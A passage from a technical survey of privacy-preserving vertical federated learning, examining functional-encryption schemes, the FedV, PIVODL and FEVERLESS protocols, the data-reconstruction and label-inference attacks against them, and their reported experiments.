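An inner-product key multiplies hidden numbers by known ones, so computing the gradient's mixed terms while both columns stay encrypted requires a quadratic scheme. Chen and colleagues write the general quadratic function as ⟨c, x ⊗ x⟩, where x is the list of all the parties' numbers, x ⊗ x is the list of all their pairwise products, and c holds the coefficient of each product.

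For the bank's column (2, 1) and the shop's column (3, 4), x is (2, 1, 3, 4) and there are 16 products. Setting c to 1 for the product of the first and third numbers and for that of the second and fourth, and to 0 elsewhere, gives the mixed term from the running example, 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. The drawback of this flexibility is that the length of c grows with the square of the amount of data, so two parties with 1,000 numbers each need four million coefficients.

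A pairing makes the multiplication possible. It takes gᵃ and gᵇ and returns an element of a second group with ab in the exponent. Elements of the second group cannot go through the pairing again, so the method is limited to products of two hidden numbers. The answer is still in an exponent, so decryption ends with a search for it.

Agrawal, Goyal and Tomida published the first multi-input quadratic scheme in 2021 and a stronger one in 2022. The later scheme protects an honest party even if the adversary has obtained some of the other parties' encryption keys, which matters when competitors train a model together. Both schemes have only game-based security proofs. Chen and colleagues used the 2022 scheme to train models without revealing the prediction errors.

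The schemes differ in how well they would survive a large quantum computer, which could calculate discrete logarithms and factor large numbers.

| Function | Year | Assumption | Resists known quantum attacks? | Discrete-logarithm search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, one sender | 2015 | DDH | No | Yes |
| | | LWE | Yes | No |
| Any function, several senders | 2014 | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Depends on the obfuscation | Not practical to run |
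| Inner product, several senders | 2016 | Pairings | No | Yes |
| | 2018 | DDH | No | Yes |
| | | LWE | Yes | No |
| | | Composite residuosity | No | No |
| Quadratic, several senders | 2021, 2022 | Pairings | No | Yes |

LWE is the safest choice against quantum attacks, and the US post-quantum standard for exchanging keys relies on a close relative of it. The quadratic schemes covered here have no LWE-based version, so their stored ciphertexts carry the same long-term risk as Paillier's.

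### What the permitted results give away

All these proofs concern input privacy, but the permitted results can reveal a great deal. In the running example, the key for (1, 2) returned 4, which fits many possible columns. Suppose the authority also issues a key for (1, 1), which returns 3. The aggregator then has two equations, x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 and x₁ + x₂ = 3, whose only solution is the bank's column, (2, 1).

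Anyone who holds keys for ℓ linearly independent function vectors can recover an encrypted list of ℓ numbers in full. Abdalla and colleagues point out that this follows from inner products themselves, whatever the scheme. The security game does not rule it out, because with that many keys only two identical messages satisfy its condition. The key authority must therefore limit the number of keys and refuse a key for (1, 0), which would return the first entry.

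An attacker often needs fewer than ℓ results, because real data have regularities. Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen*, measured this for classifiers that work on encrypted inputs. Practical schemes cannot run a whole neural network under encryption, so functional keys compute a few linear or quadratic functions of the encrypted input, and the server runs the rest of the network on the decrypted results. The server therefore sees these intermediate values as well as the final answer. Carpov and colleagues compared what an attacker can infer from the answer alone with what it can infer from the intermediate values.

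Their attacker is a semi-honest server that has similar, unencrypted data of its own. It runs the known functions on that data and trains a second neural network to reconstruct the inputs from the results. On MNIST, a single intermediate value revealed little more than the predicted digit, so the best reconstruction was roughly an average image of that digit. Five values gave a moderate gain, with an error between 1.11 and 1.5 times smaller than with the predicted digit alone, depending on the digit. With ten values, the reconstructions showed the writer's own style.

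The second test used US census records of about 50,000 people and a classifier that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Given six to ten intermediate values, the attacker could tell with very high confidence that a given person was male, which the classifier was not meant to reveal. Carpov and colleagues acknowledge that results for the rarest racial categories are less reliable because the data contained few examples.

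Quadratic functions leaked about as much as linear ones, and the number of keys affected leakage far more than the kind of function did. This suggests that issuing fewer keys is a simple defence. An earlier quadratic classifier used ten keys, one for each digit. Carpov and colleagues ran a small neural network on the decrypted values, which let them match the accuracy of that kind of model with five keys and so reduce the leakage.

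The same weakness affects text. *Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering using Functional Encryption* (2020) describes a filter that classifies each email from 20 decrypted numbers. A model trained on those numbers could detect whether an email contained certain telling words. One countermeasure is to train the first part of the network against a simulated attacker, so that its outputs remain useful for the task but not for guessing a chosen private trait. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of machine learning with functional encryption, this prevents leakage only to some extent. Carpov and colleagues argue that it protects only the trait its designers chose, and that their reconstruction method would still work because such a system issues so many keys.

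CryptoNN had excluded these attacks by assuming that the server would not collect representative data. Ioniță and Ioniță showed that the server does not need such data. In CryptoNN and FENet, the server decrypts the outputs of the network's first layer, which are inner products of the hidden input with weights the server knows. If the layer has at least as many independent outputs as the input has numbers, the server can solve the equations and recover the input exactly, from one record and without any training. On small colour photographs, they needed only three of the 16 channels in the first layer of a standard image network, and rounding accounted for the error of around 10⁻²⁹.

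When the layer had fewer outputs than the input had values, the researchers added the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar values. For images of 1,024 pixels and a layer of 350 outputs, this cut the average squared error from 0.0347 to 0.0157, and the computation took less than half a second on an ordinary computer. The assumption does not carry over to categories or text. Customer tables are still at risk, however, because they may have only a few dozen columns. A first layer of ordinary size has more outputs than that, so the exact method applies.

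Reusing ciphertexts exposes the data further. CryptoNN encrypts the training data once and issues new keys whenever the weights change, so every step can add equations about the same records. Ioniță and Ioniță describe this attack but did not test it. FENet gives each record its own public key, which stops the server from using one record's keys on another, but the main attack still needs only one step. FENet's optional function-hiding encryption, which conceals the function vector inside the key, does not help either, because the server already knows the weights.

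Their remedy is to keep the first layer's weights with the data owner. In the simpler of their two designs, the owner computes the first layer and sends the outputs to the server unencrypted, which amounts to an ordinary exchange of embeddings. Training on MNIST took two minutes and reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 52 hours and 95.5% for CryptoNN. The server sees the same kind of first-layer outputs as in CryptoNN but no longer knows the weights behind them. The argument for the design's safety only compares the number of unknowns with the number of equations, which is weaker than a proof. Still, the design protects the data at least as well as CryptoNN does, so CryptoNN's encrypted computation gave no extra privacy from the server.

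## FedV: gradients from functional encryption, 2021

*CryptoNN* (Xu, Joshi and Li, 2019) was the first to train a neural network under functional encryption, but it required every data owner to have complete rows. *NN-EMD* (Xu, Joshi and Li, 2020) extended the approach to owners with different columns, who upload their encrypted tables to a server that does the training. FedV applies functional encryption to vertical federated learning. Xu and colleagues at IBM Research and the University of Pittsburgh presented it at a security workshop in November 2021.

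FedV removes three limits of Hardy and colleagues' protocol. The parties never contact each other during training, there can be more than two of them, and logistic regression can use the exact S-curve. However, using the exact curve requires the label holder to show its labels to the aggregator.

### One round of training

The key authority first sets up two inner-product encryption schemes, the 2015 one for a single sender and the 2018 one for several. It gives each party its encryption keys and a secret random seed that all the parties share. The aggregator matches the rows the way Hardy and colleagues' coordinator does.

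The sum across the parties, which gives each record's prediction error, combines numbers from different organisations, so FedV uses the multi-input scheme for it. A single party owns each column, so the single-input scheme is enough for the sum of error times feature value down the records. For each batch, the round goes as follows:

1. The aggregator sends each party the current weights for that party's own features, with the number and size of the batch.
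2. Each party uses the secret seed to pick the records in the batch. All of them arrive at the same records.
3. Each party computes its partial prediction for every record. The label holder encrypts the label minus its partial prediction, and the others encrypt their partial predictions with a minus sign. All use the multi-input scheme.
4. Each party also encrypts its feature values for the batch, column by column, with the single-input scheme. It sends everything to the aggregator in one message.
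5. The aggregator asks the key authority for the functional key for a list of ones, one per party. With this key it decrypts the sum of the parties' values for each record, which is the prediction error.
6. The aggregator sends the list of errors to the key authority and gets the functional key for that list. With this key it decrypts, for each feature, the sum of error times feature value.
7. The aggregator scales these sums to get the gradient and updates the weights.

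Xu and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the method. They send each party only its own weights, both to send less data and because a party that saw all the weights could tell whether its features matter more than its partners'.

In the running example, both weights are 1, the bank's feature is (2, 1), the shop's is (3, 4) and the labels are 6 and 7.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 |
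|---|---|---|
| Bank encrypts label minus partial prediction | 6 − 2 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Shop encrypts minus its partial prediction | −3 | −4 |
| Aggregator decrypts the sum, using the key for (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The aggregator now requests a key for (1, 2). The key gives 4 for the bank's encrypted column and 11 for the shop's, so the gradient is (−4, −11) and the new weights are 1.04 and 1.11, the same as without encryption.

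FedV avoids the mixed terms that made this calculation hard by revealing the errors to the aggregator. Multiplying a known error by a feature requires only an inner-product key, not the slower quadratic schemes. The aggregator can also compute the training loss from the errors without any further messages, whereas Hardy and colleagues needed a separate protocol for that.

### What each participant sees

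| Participant | Sees | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its own data; its weight, 1 and then 1.04 | The shop's feature and weight; the errors |
| Shop | Its own data; its weight, 1 and then 1.11 | The labels; the bank's feature and weight; the errors |
| Aggregator | Both weights; the errors, (1, 2); the sums, 4 and 11 | The features, the labels and the identities of the customers in the batch |
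| Key authority | The requested lists, (1, 1) and (1, 2) | The ciphertexts and the decrypted sums |

A party can learn something about the others' data from the weights. If the shop or the bank knows the learning rate and the batch size, it can work out its own entry in the gradient from the change in its weight.

The key authority learns every prediction error that the aggregator learns, because the aggregator sends it the list (1, 2), which contains the error for each customer in the batch. Xu and colleagues say that the lists sent to the authority contain only weights for combining ciphertexts and no private information. That is true of (1, 1), which only shows which parties replied, but not of (1, 2). FedV assumes that everyone trusts the authority fully, which covers this disclosure, but an organisation that takes on the role should know that it will receive the errors.

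The aggregator sees more than the gradient it needs for the update. Chen and colleagues criticised this in 2023 and designed a version that hides the errors.

### Checks on the requested keys

A key for (0, 1) instead of (1, 1) would decrypt the shop's values alone, −3 and −4. The aggregator knows that the shop's weight is 1, so it would then have the shop's whole column. In the second decryption, a key that covered only one record would reveal that customer's feature values.

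In FedV, the key authority therefore inspects every request before issuing a key. For the sum across parties, the list must have one entry per party, and the entries must add up to at least t, the smallest number of parties whose values the aggregator may combine. With t = 2, the authority refuses the list (0, 1). For the sum down the records, the list must have one entry per record in the batch.

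The threshold works in this example, but the check on the list of errors is weak because it covers only the list's length, and (1, 0) is as long as (1, 2). Xu and colleagues say that their safeguards hold even against an "actively curious" aggregator, but their proof assumes that the authority refuses lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which the published procedure does not do. The authority also cannot tell whether a list contains real prediction errors, because it never sees the ciphertexts. These gaps do not matter if the aggregator is semi-honest, but the check adds little protection if it is not.

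### Secret batches

The aggregator can learn a party's value using only requests that pass every check. It combines all the parties' values for a customer in one batch, then leaves one party out when the same customer appears in a later batch. Subtracting one result from the other isolates the missing party's value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the key authority cannot prevent this. They defend against it by hiding from the aggregator which customers are in which batch, so that it cannot tell which results to subtract.

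The parties pick the batches with a hash chain, a technique from one-time passwords. A hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Starting from the shared seed r, each party applies the function many times and uses the results in reverse order. If one batch depends on the result after 100 applications, the next depends on the result after 99. Anyone who learned the value for one batch would have to reverse the function to get the value for the next. Because the parties know r, they can compute any value in the chain and choose the same batches without sending each other anything.

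Keeping the batches secret also has to stop the aggregator from combining equations across rounds to recover the data. Each round gives it one equation per feature, and Abdalla and colleagues had already noted that enough independent inner products determine the hidden list. The running example has only two records, so every round uses the same batch. In the first round, the aggregator learns that x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 for the bank's column. After the update, the errors are 0.59 and 1.52 and the decrypted sum is 2.70, so 0.59x₁ + 1.52x₂ = 2.70. The only solution to both equations is (2, 1), the bank's data. With thousands of records and small random batches, the aggregator does not know which equations concern the same customers. The protection therefore depends on the batches being small compared with the dataset, and on nobody telling the aggregator the seed.

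The aggregator can use a key more than once even when the batches are secret. The ciphertexts have no tag linking them to a round, and Chen and colleagues noted that a key from one round also works on ciphertexts from another.

### Drop-outs and collusion

If any party except the label holder loses its connection, the others can carry on. The aggregator waits for a set time, puts a 0 in the list for each party that has not replied, and requests a key for the shortened sum. The missing party can rejoin later without new encryption keys. Hardy and colleagues' protocol cannot continue when a party drops out, because each data owner needs the other's message before it can proceed.

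The update becomes less accurate, though, because a zero in the list treats the missing party's partial predictions as zero. If the shop dropped out of the running example, the errors would be 4 and 6 instead of 1 and 2, and the bank's sum would be 4·2 + 6·1 = 14 instead of 4. The bank's weight would then change by more than three times as much as it should. The missing party's own weights would get no update from the data. Xu and colleagues did not test how many such rounds a model can tolerate. The example also shows why the threshold matters, since 4 and 6 are exactly the values that the bank encrypted and the result would reveal them. With two parties, t has to be 2, so neither can drop out, and allowing dropouts is useful only for larger groups.

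FedV stays secure if all the parties but one collude with each other, but not if a party colludes with the aggregator. When the bank and the shop are the only parties, the bank knows that it encrypted 4 and 6, and the aggregator knows that the sums were 1 and 2, so together they can work out that the shop contributed −3 and −4. With more parties, the aggregator would need help from all but one of them to work out the last party's values this way, but a single party could give it the seed, and the batches would no longer be secret.

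Xu and colleagues argue that large companies often run the aggregator, and that an attacker inside such a company would find it hard to change the protocol unnoticed. They suggest a central bank as the key authority in the banking industry and a consultancy in other industries. With an encryption scheme that needs no authority, the parties could inspect the requested lists themselves. Without such a scheme, the bank and the shop need two more organisations, one to aggregate and one to issue keys.

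### When the aggregator gets the labels

For a linear model, the bank subtracts its partial prediction from the label and encrypts the result, so the label itself never leaves the bank. This works because the error is a sum, and the parties can add its terms in any order.

In logistic regression, the total score must go through the S-curve before it is compared with the label. No party knows the total, so the aggregator must apply the curve. Suppose the bank had already mixed in the label, and the aggregator decrypted "label minus total score" and got 0. If the label and score were both 1, the predicted probability would be 0.73 and the error 0.27. If both were 0, the predicted probability would be 0.5 and the error −0.5. The aggregator could not tell these cases apart, even though they require changes in opposite directions.

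FedV solves this by sending the labels to the aggregator in plaintext. The parties encrypt only their partial scores. The aggregator decrypts the total score of each record, applies the S-curve, compares the result with the label and continues as before. It therefore sees the score, label and error of every record in the batch.

The same rule applies to support vector machines, classifiers that try to leave a wide margin between two classes. With labels written as 1 and −1, the method multiplies each record's score by its label. If the product is at least 1, the record is safely on the right side and has no effect on the gradient. Otherwise the feature values are multiplied by

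−2·y·(1 − y·z),

where y is the label and z the score. A record with a label of 1 and a score of 0.4 gets a factor of −1.2, and one with a label of 1 and a score of 1.5 gets 0. The aggregator cannot work out the factor without the label.

Xu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that hiding the labels from the aggregator would require heavy communication between the parties, that the other parties' features remain encrypted, and that the aggregator does not know which records are in a batch. The last two points explain why the shop need not worry, but they do little for the bank, whose labels the aggregator sees. They define the adversary's goal as learning the parties' features, so exposed labels do not count as a failure. In their own example, a regulator would give the aggregator the money-laundering flag for each account in every batch, without names but with a score attached. A regulator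 might accept that if it ran the aggregator itself, but then the label holder and the aggregator would be the same organisation, which the rule against collusion excludes.

Label holders who object can instead use Hardy and colleagues' straight-line approximation. It makes the error a simple sum again, as in a linear model, so the labels can stay encrypted. Xu and colleagues describe no such option for support vector machines.

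For logistic regression, FedV can therefore offer either of its two main attractions, the exact curve or encrypted labels, but not both. In experiments on four datasets, the exact and approximate versions reached similar accuracy, and both came close to ordinary training on pooled data. The paper claims that FedV produces better models because it can avoid the approximation, but these results do not show an advantage. On this evidence, a label holder gains little by revealing its labels to use the exact curve.

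FedV can in principle also train support vector machines with curved boundaries. These use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are, often by raising their inner product to a power. The parties would compute the similarity of every pair of records before training, then train as in the linear case. The table of similarities grows with the square of the number of records, and would have 3.6 billion entries for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The experiments covered only the linear version.

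### What the proof establishes

The paper's main theorem says that FedV protects the parties' inputs from an adversary who tries to infer a party's features or partial predictions. The proof goes through four things such an adversary might try:

- breaking the encryption, which the DDH assumption rules out;
- predicting the next batch, which would require reversing the hash function;
- solving for a hidden list from one inner product, which fails because one equation with several unknowns has many solutions;
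- collecting several inner products about the same records, which fails because the batches are secret.

The arguments about encryption and hashing rest on standard assumptions. The arguments about equations show only that an adversary cannot determine the hidden values exactly. The adversary may still be able to estimate them well, as Carpov and colleagues did with handwritten digits. FedV has no simulation proof of the kind that Boneh and colleagues proposed, and even in such a proof the errors would count as permitted outputs.

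### Counting the messages

Xu and colleagues compare the number of encrypted messages per step for n parties:

| | Hardy and colleagues | FedV |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4n − 2 | n |
| Loss | (n² + 3n)/2 | n |

With two parties, computing the gradient takes six messages in the older protocol and two in FedV, and computing the loss takes five in the older protocol and two in FedV. With 15 parties, the formulas give 58 messages for the older protocol and 15 for FedV to compute the gradient, and 135 and 15 to compute the loss, although the older protocol was designed for only two parties.

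These counts understate FedV's communication. The n messages are the parties' encrypted replies, and the count leaves out the messages that send the weights to the parties, the two requests to the key authority and the two answers. With two parties, the full total is eight messages per batch. On a slow connection, the number of stages that have to happen one after another matters more. FedV has six: the weights go out, the replies come back, and then each of the two keys takes a request and an answer. Hardy and colleagues' protocol has four. On a poster about FedV, Xu and colleagues also draw the older protocol as four steps, but they draw FedV as a single step.

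FedV compares better as the group grows because it always has six stages, while a chain in which each party adds its share to the encrypted error gets longer with every new member. Xu and colleagues also point out that regulation or poor connections may prevent the parties from contacting each other directly. In that case, the design works only if each party communicates solely with the centre, however many there are.

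### Experiments

Xu and colleagues wrote their own versions of both protocols in Python and tested them on four small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing machine learning. They split the features equally between two parties and trained logistic regression models. FedV cut training time by about 70% on the ionosphere dataset of radar signals and by about 10% on the satellite images. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to the sizes of the datasets and how quickly the models converged. FedV also cut the data sent over 20 training epochs by more than 80% on all four datasets.

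| Dataset | Training records | Features | Hardy and colleagues | FedV | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 288 | 34 | 9.37 MB | 1.65 MB | 82% |
| Phishing websites | 1,120 | 10 | 25.57 MB | 1.98 MB | 92% |
| Satellite images | 4,432 | 36 | 147.7 MB | 28.04 MB | 81% |
| Handwritten digits (OptDigits) | 3,808 | 64 | 168.48 MB | 32.74 MB | 81% |

All the participants were processes on one eight-core computer, and the measurements include no network delay. The paper credits much of the time saved to the absence of messages between the parties, but such messages take very little time on a single machine. Its breakdown of the ionosphere run suggests that the saving came from computation, since both the aggregator and the parties had more work to do in the older protocol. These tests don't show how the two would compare over a real network, where FedV's six stages would add delay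 but its smaller messages would reduce it.

The reported amounts of data sent look too small for the protocol. In FedV, each party re-encrypts its feature values each time they appear in a batch. For the ionosphere dataset, 20 passes over 288 records with 34 features produce 195,840 encrypted values. The reported 1.65 MB allows only about 8 bytes for each, and the figures for the other three datasets allow between 6 and 9 bytes. At the 32 bytes per value of a standard elliptic curve, the encrypted features alone would take 6.3 MB for ionosphere and 156 MB for OptDigits, which would eliminate most of the saving for OptDigits. The test runs may have reused ciphertexts or used keys too short for real use, or "epoch" may mean less than a full pass. The paper does not state the key lengths for either system, so the reported reductions of 80–90% should be treated with caution.

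Xu and colleagues also varied the number of parties from two to 15, using logistic regression on OptDigits. Accuracy reached 100% in every case, and training time grew in proportion to the number of parties. With 14 parties, 100 iterations took about 10 seconds, compared with about 9.5 seconds without encryption. This 5% overhead is low for functional encryption. In its designers' tests, CryptoNN increased training time from 4 hours to 57. FedV looks up most small results in a table prepared in advance, but this does not reduce the computation needed for encryption.

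The largest test trained a linear support vector machine on MNIST for 100 passes in batches of eight and reached accuracy comparable to training on pooled data. Small differences in accuracy between FedV and ordinary training come from rounding. This run raises the same doubt as the figures for data sent. It had 750,000 steps, each with eight images of 784 pixels, so encrypting every batch afresh would take 4.7 billion encryptions. The time axis on the run's graph spans about eight hours, which would mean about 160,000 encryptions a second on one computer.

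In *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques*, Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller (2026) found functional encryption much slower than a modern form of homomorphic encryption. They had three clients encrypt a list of model weights and a server add them up. For a model with 83,126 weights, they estimated that multi-input functional encryption took over 700 times as long to encrypt as CKKS, a homomorphic scheme that packs many numbers into one ciphertext. Decrypting and adding took more than 20 times as long, and the ciphertexts were about 1.9 times larger. They timed each operation once, on one machine, and left out the time for generating keys.

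This narrows what FedV's 2021 experiments can support, but it does not directly contradict their results. Wang and colleagues tested the sums that arise when data is split by record, and Hardy and colleagues used Paillier encryption, which in its basic form needs a separate ciphertext for every number. FedV was faster than one implementation of a Paillier protocol from 2017. A company choosing between the two kinds of encryption today would need a comparison with a packed scheme, on vertically split data and over a real network.

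## When labels are spread over several organisations, 2021 to 2022

FedV and Hardy and colleagues' protocol both rely on one party that holds every record's label. Many collaborations have no such party. Hospitals in one region may treat the same patients but run different tests, so each has diagnoses for only some of them. *PIVODL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a financial example in which two firms share many customers but each has credit ratings for only some of them. *FEVERLESS* (Wang, Ersoy and colleagues, 2024, first published online in 2022) adds a heart hospital and a psychiatric centre that each keep the Covid-19 test results of their own registered patients.

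PIVODL and FEVERLESS are two protocols for this situation, and they define it in almost the same way. Every party has at least one feature for all the records, and labels for only some of them. In FEVERLESS, several parties may hold the label of the same record, and a party that needs it can ask any of them, which works only if the copies agree. Wang (2024), the first author of FEVERLESS, warns in the thesis *Secure and resilient federated learning* that hospitals' labels may be inconsistent, but FEVERLESS has no step for settling disagreements.

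### Where the labels enter a decision tree

Both protocols train gradient-boosted trees, a popular kind of model for tables of customer or patient data. A decision tree sorts records by yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account is less than three years old, until each record reaches a leaf with a number attached. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. The sum of a record's leaf values is its score, which the S-curve turns into a probability p. For a yes-or-no label y, the widely used XGBoost method gives each record two numbers:

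g = p − y and h = p(1 − p).

The first is the prediction error with its sign reversed, so anyone who knows g and p can calculate the label. The second measures how strongly p responds to a change in the score.

To grow a tree, XGBoost tries many candidate splits of the records in a node. Let G and H be the sums of g and h over the whole node, with subscripts L and R for the records that go left and right. The gain from a split is

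½·[G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ,

where λ and γ are constants that discourage overly complicated trees. The split with the largest gain wins. A leaf gets the value −G/(H + λ).

Suppose an insurer joins the bank and the shop. The bank knows how long each customer has had an account, and the labels are spread over the three firms. Before the first tree, p is 0.5 for every customer, so every h is 0.25.

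| Customer | Account age | Repaid? | Label held by | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | No | Bank | 0.5 |
| B | 2 years | No | Shop | 0.5 |
| C | 5 years | Yes | Bank | −0.5 |
| D | 8 years | Yes | Insurer | −0.5 |

With λ = 1 and γ = 0, a split at three years has G_L = 1 and G_R = −1, and its gain is 0.67. Separating A from the rest has a gain of only 0.17. (The 2021 version of PIVODL and the FEVERLESS paper both print the formula without the squares, which would give the better split a gain of 0. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *PIVODL*, print it correctly.)

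The bank cannot compute these gains alone because it lacks the gradients of B and D. If a single party held all the labels, it could use an earlier system, SecureBoost. The label holder encrypts every g and h with Paillier's scheme, the other parties add up the encrypted values for each candidate split, and the label holder decrypts the sums. Decrypting them gives the label holder no new information about the labels, since it already has them all.

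With distributed labels, whoever decrypts a sum may learn about someone else's customers. If the bank sees that the gradient sum G_L is 0.5 for customer A alone and 1 for A and B together, it can subtract to find that B's gradient is 0.5, so B did not repay. Zhu and colleagues call this a differential attack, and it also works by comparing the sums for a node and one of its branches. Encrypting the gradients before adding them doesn't help if the bank sees the totals.

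### PIVODL: separating the records from the sums

PIVODL's answer is to ensure that the party that knows which records are in a candidate split does not see the sums. Each feature owner randomly picks another party as its decryptor. (The paper calls them the "source client" and the "split client".) The parties then build a tree as follows:

1. Each party creates a Paillier key pair, publishes the public key and tells the others which records it has labels for.
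2. The parties work out G and H for the first node. One randomly chosen party adds up the encrypted contributions, and another decrypts the totals and announces them.
3. For each candidate split, the feature owner finds the records that go left. It sends every other party the part of this list for which that party holds labels.
4. Each party adds up g and h over its part of the list, encrypts the two sums with the decryptor's public key and returns them to the owner.
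5. The owner adds its own sums in encrypted form and sends the totals to the decryptor under a temporary number.
6. The decryptor computes the gains. The decryptors compare their best results, and the winner returns the temporary number to the owner, which privately records the feature and the threshold.
7. The owner announces which records belong to the next node, the decryptor announces that node's G and H, and the parties repeat from step 3.

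Suppose the bank picks the insurer as its decryptor. For the split at three years, the shop encrypts B's 0.5 so that only the insurer can read it. The bank adds A's 0.5, and the insurer decrypts a total of 1 without knowing which customers are included.

Step 7 brings the list and the sums back together for the split that the parties adopt. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this can expose gradients. They therefore have a party refuse to answer if its part of the list is below a minimum size, which was ten records in their tests, and the owner drops that split. This minimum protects single records better than groups. In the first tree, where p is the same for every record, G and the number of records together reveal exactly how many labels in the group are positive. The parties must also not collude. If an owner and its decryptor shared their data, they would have both the lists and the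 sums. Zhu and colleagues' threat model covers only semi-honest parties and does not address collusion.

The leaf values also leak information about the labels. Every party needs them to update the predictions for its own labelled records, but the feature owner knows which records are in the leaf, including those whose labels belong to others. It can therefore update the predictions for those records too, and these approach the true labels as trees are added. To limit the leak, the decryptor restricts the leaf value to a fixed range and adds random noise to the copy it sends to the feature owner. The other parties get the exact value. Zhu and colleagues call this partial differential privacy.

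They tested the system on 30,000 credit-card customers, 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank and 19,735 readings of household energy use. Accuracy was about 82% on the credit-card data and 90% on the bank data, and the noise made almost no difference, partly because it never reaches the values used for the final predictions. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here. About 78% of the card customers paid on time and 88% of the bank's customers declined the deposit on offer, so a model that predicted the more common outcome for everyone would score nearly as well.

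Training six trees on the energy data took about 800 seconds with encryption and 350 without. With trees six levels deep, the parties exchanged 425 MB with encryption and 290 MB without. Encryption adds fairly little traffic because the parties encrypt only sums, not each record's gradient. The running time with encryption grows in proportion to the number of parties. These experiments used 512-bit keys. Researchers first factored a number of that length in 1999, so a secure version would need longer keys and be much slower.

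Zhu and colleagues also measured how well a party could guess other parties' labels from the leaf values it received. Without noise, the guesses were right 69% of the time on the credit-card data and 62% on the bank data. With noise, they were right between 23% and 41% of the time on the credit-card data and between 14% and 40% on the bank data, with no steady trend as ε changed. The researchers treat anything below 50% as proof that no label has leaked, but someone who is wrong 86% of the time on a yes-or-no question can reverse every guess and be right 86% of the time. The 69% is also lower than the score from always guessing that the customer paid. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much the leaf values reveal or how much the noise helps.

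### FEVERLESS: masks that cancel, and noise from a random party

FEVERLESS, by a team that includes all four designers of PIVODL, replaces Paillier encryption with masks that cancel when the parties' messages are added. At the start, each pair of parties agrees on a secret over a public channel, using a standard Diffie–Hellman key exchange. For each new sum, both parties hash the secret with a counter to get the same fresh mask. One adds the mask to its message, and the other subtracts it from its own.

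In the example, the bank asks for the missing part of G_L for the split at three years. The organisations multiply the gradients by ten and calculate modulo 100. The shop must contribute 5 for customer B, and the insurer contributes 0. The masks are 23 for the bank and the shop, 41 for the bank and the insurer, and 68 for the shop and the insurer.

| Party | Contribution | Masks | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|
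| Bank | 0 | −23 − 41 | 36 |
| Shop | 5 | +23 − 68 | 60 |
| Insurer | 0 | +41 + 68 | 9 |

The masked values add to 105, which wraps round to 5. The bank learns nothing from 60 or 9 alone. But the total is B's gradient, because B is the only customer on the list whose label the bank lacks. Masks hide who contributed what but do not stop the differential attack, so the total also needs noise.

The model would be much less accurate if every party added its own noise, so FEVERLESS uses a lottery to choose one noise leader for each sum from the parties other than the feature owner. Each of these parties uses its secret key to compute a score that nobody else can predict but everyone can check, and the party with the highest score becomes the leader. The leader publishes a second score as a threshold, and parties that beat it send the leader some noise, each contribution hidden under a further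 random number. The leader adds some of these contributions to its own message, and the parties that sent them subtract their random numbers from their own messages. The feature owner gets the true sum plus an amount of noise that even the leader does not know.

Wang and colleagues prove that the masks protect each party's values when up to n − 2 of the n parties collude. The two remaining parties share a mask that the colluders don't know, so the colluders can learn at most the sum of those two parties' values. If n − 1 parties colluded, they could subtract everything they knew and recover the last party's value. Wang and colleagues describe the masking as perfectly secret, but the masks come from a key exchange and a hash function, so the protection is only as strong as those.

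The noise is less robust, because a coalition that supplied all of it can remove it. Wang and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.938 that the noise survives when eight of ten parties collude. Their settings for this example have eight contributors chosen from a pool of five, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Even if it is right, the coalition could remove the noise from about one sum in sixteen, and training needs a sum for every candidate split in every node of every tree. The threat model assumes that an honest party adds noise each time.

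The experiments used the same credit-card and bank data as PIVODL, plus measurements from 1,372 genuine and forged banknotes. Wang and colleagues compared FEVERLESS with unprotected training and with a version that uses Paillier encryption. The table gives averages over models of different sizes, and the accuracy figures are for ε = 2.

| Dataset | Loss of accuracy | Extra time, FEVERLESS | Extra time, Paillier |
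|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.9% | 1% | 351% |
| Bank marketing | 3.2% | 6.5% | 155% |
| Banknotes | 30.4% | 14% | 674% |

FEVERLESS sent about as much data as unprotected training, while the Paillier version sent roughly two and a half to three times as much on the banknote data. The evidence that FEVERLESS saves time is convincing. Wang and colleagues used 1,024-bit keys for Paillier and 160-bit keys for the key exchange. Longer keys would increase FEVERLESS's advantage, since it performs its key exchange only once.

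The accuracy results are weaker than the small average losses suggest. A loss of 3.2% on the bank data leaves the model slightly below the 88% that comes from always answering "no". With ten trees of depth ten, accuracy fell from 85% at ε = 10 to 68% at ε = 1 on the bank data, and from 77% to 60% on the credit-card data. All of these are worse than always giving the more common answer. Larger models need more sums, and each sum adds more noise. If ε applies to each sum, as the paper's noise formula suggests, the privacy loss over a whole training run is also greater than the stated value. In these tests only one party added noise to each sum, which Wang and colleagues call the best case. Protection against large coalitions requires several parties to add noise, so the total would be higher than in these tests.

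FEVERLESS also treats as public which party holds each record's label. If the parties are hospitals, this could reveal where a patient was diagnosed, though not the diagnosis itself. In both protocols, the feature owner announces which records go into each branch, so everyone learns which customers fall on the same side of a threshold. The feature's name and the threshold stay secret, but a party that knows some of the customers well might guess what they have in common.

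### The cascade method for neural networks

*A Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Horizontally Partitioned Labels* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts the ordinary split neural network to labels spread over several parties. Each party with labels acts as the server for its own labelled records, collecting everyone's embeddings and returning gradients. Each of these parties works with a copy of the global model, and a separate server called the collaborator keeps the master copy.

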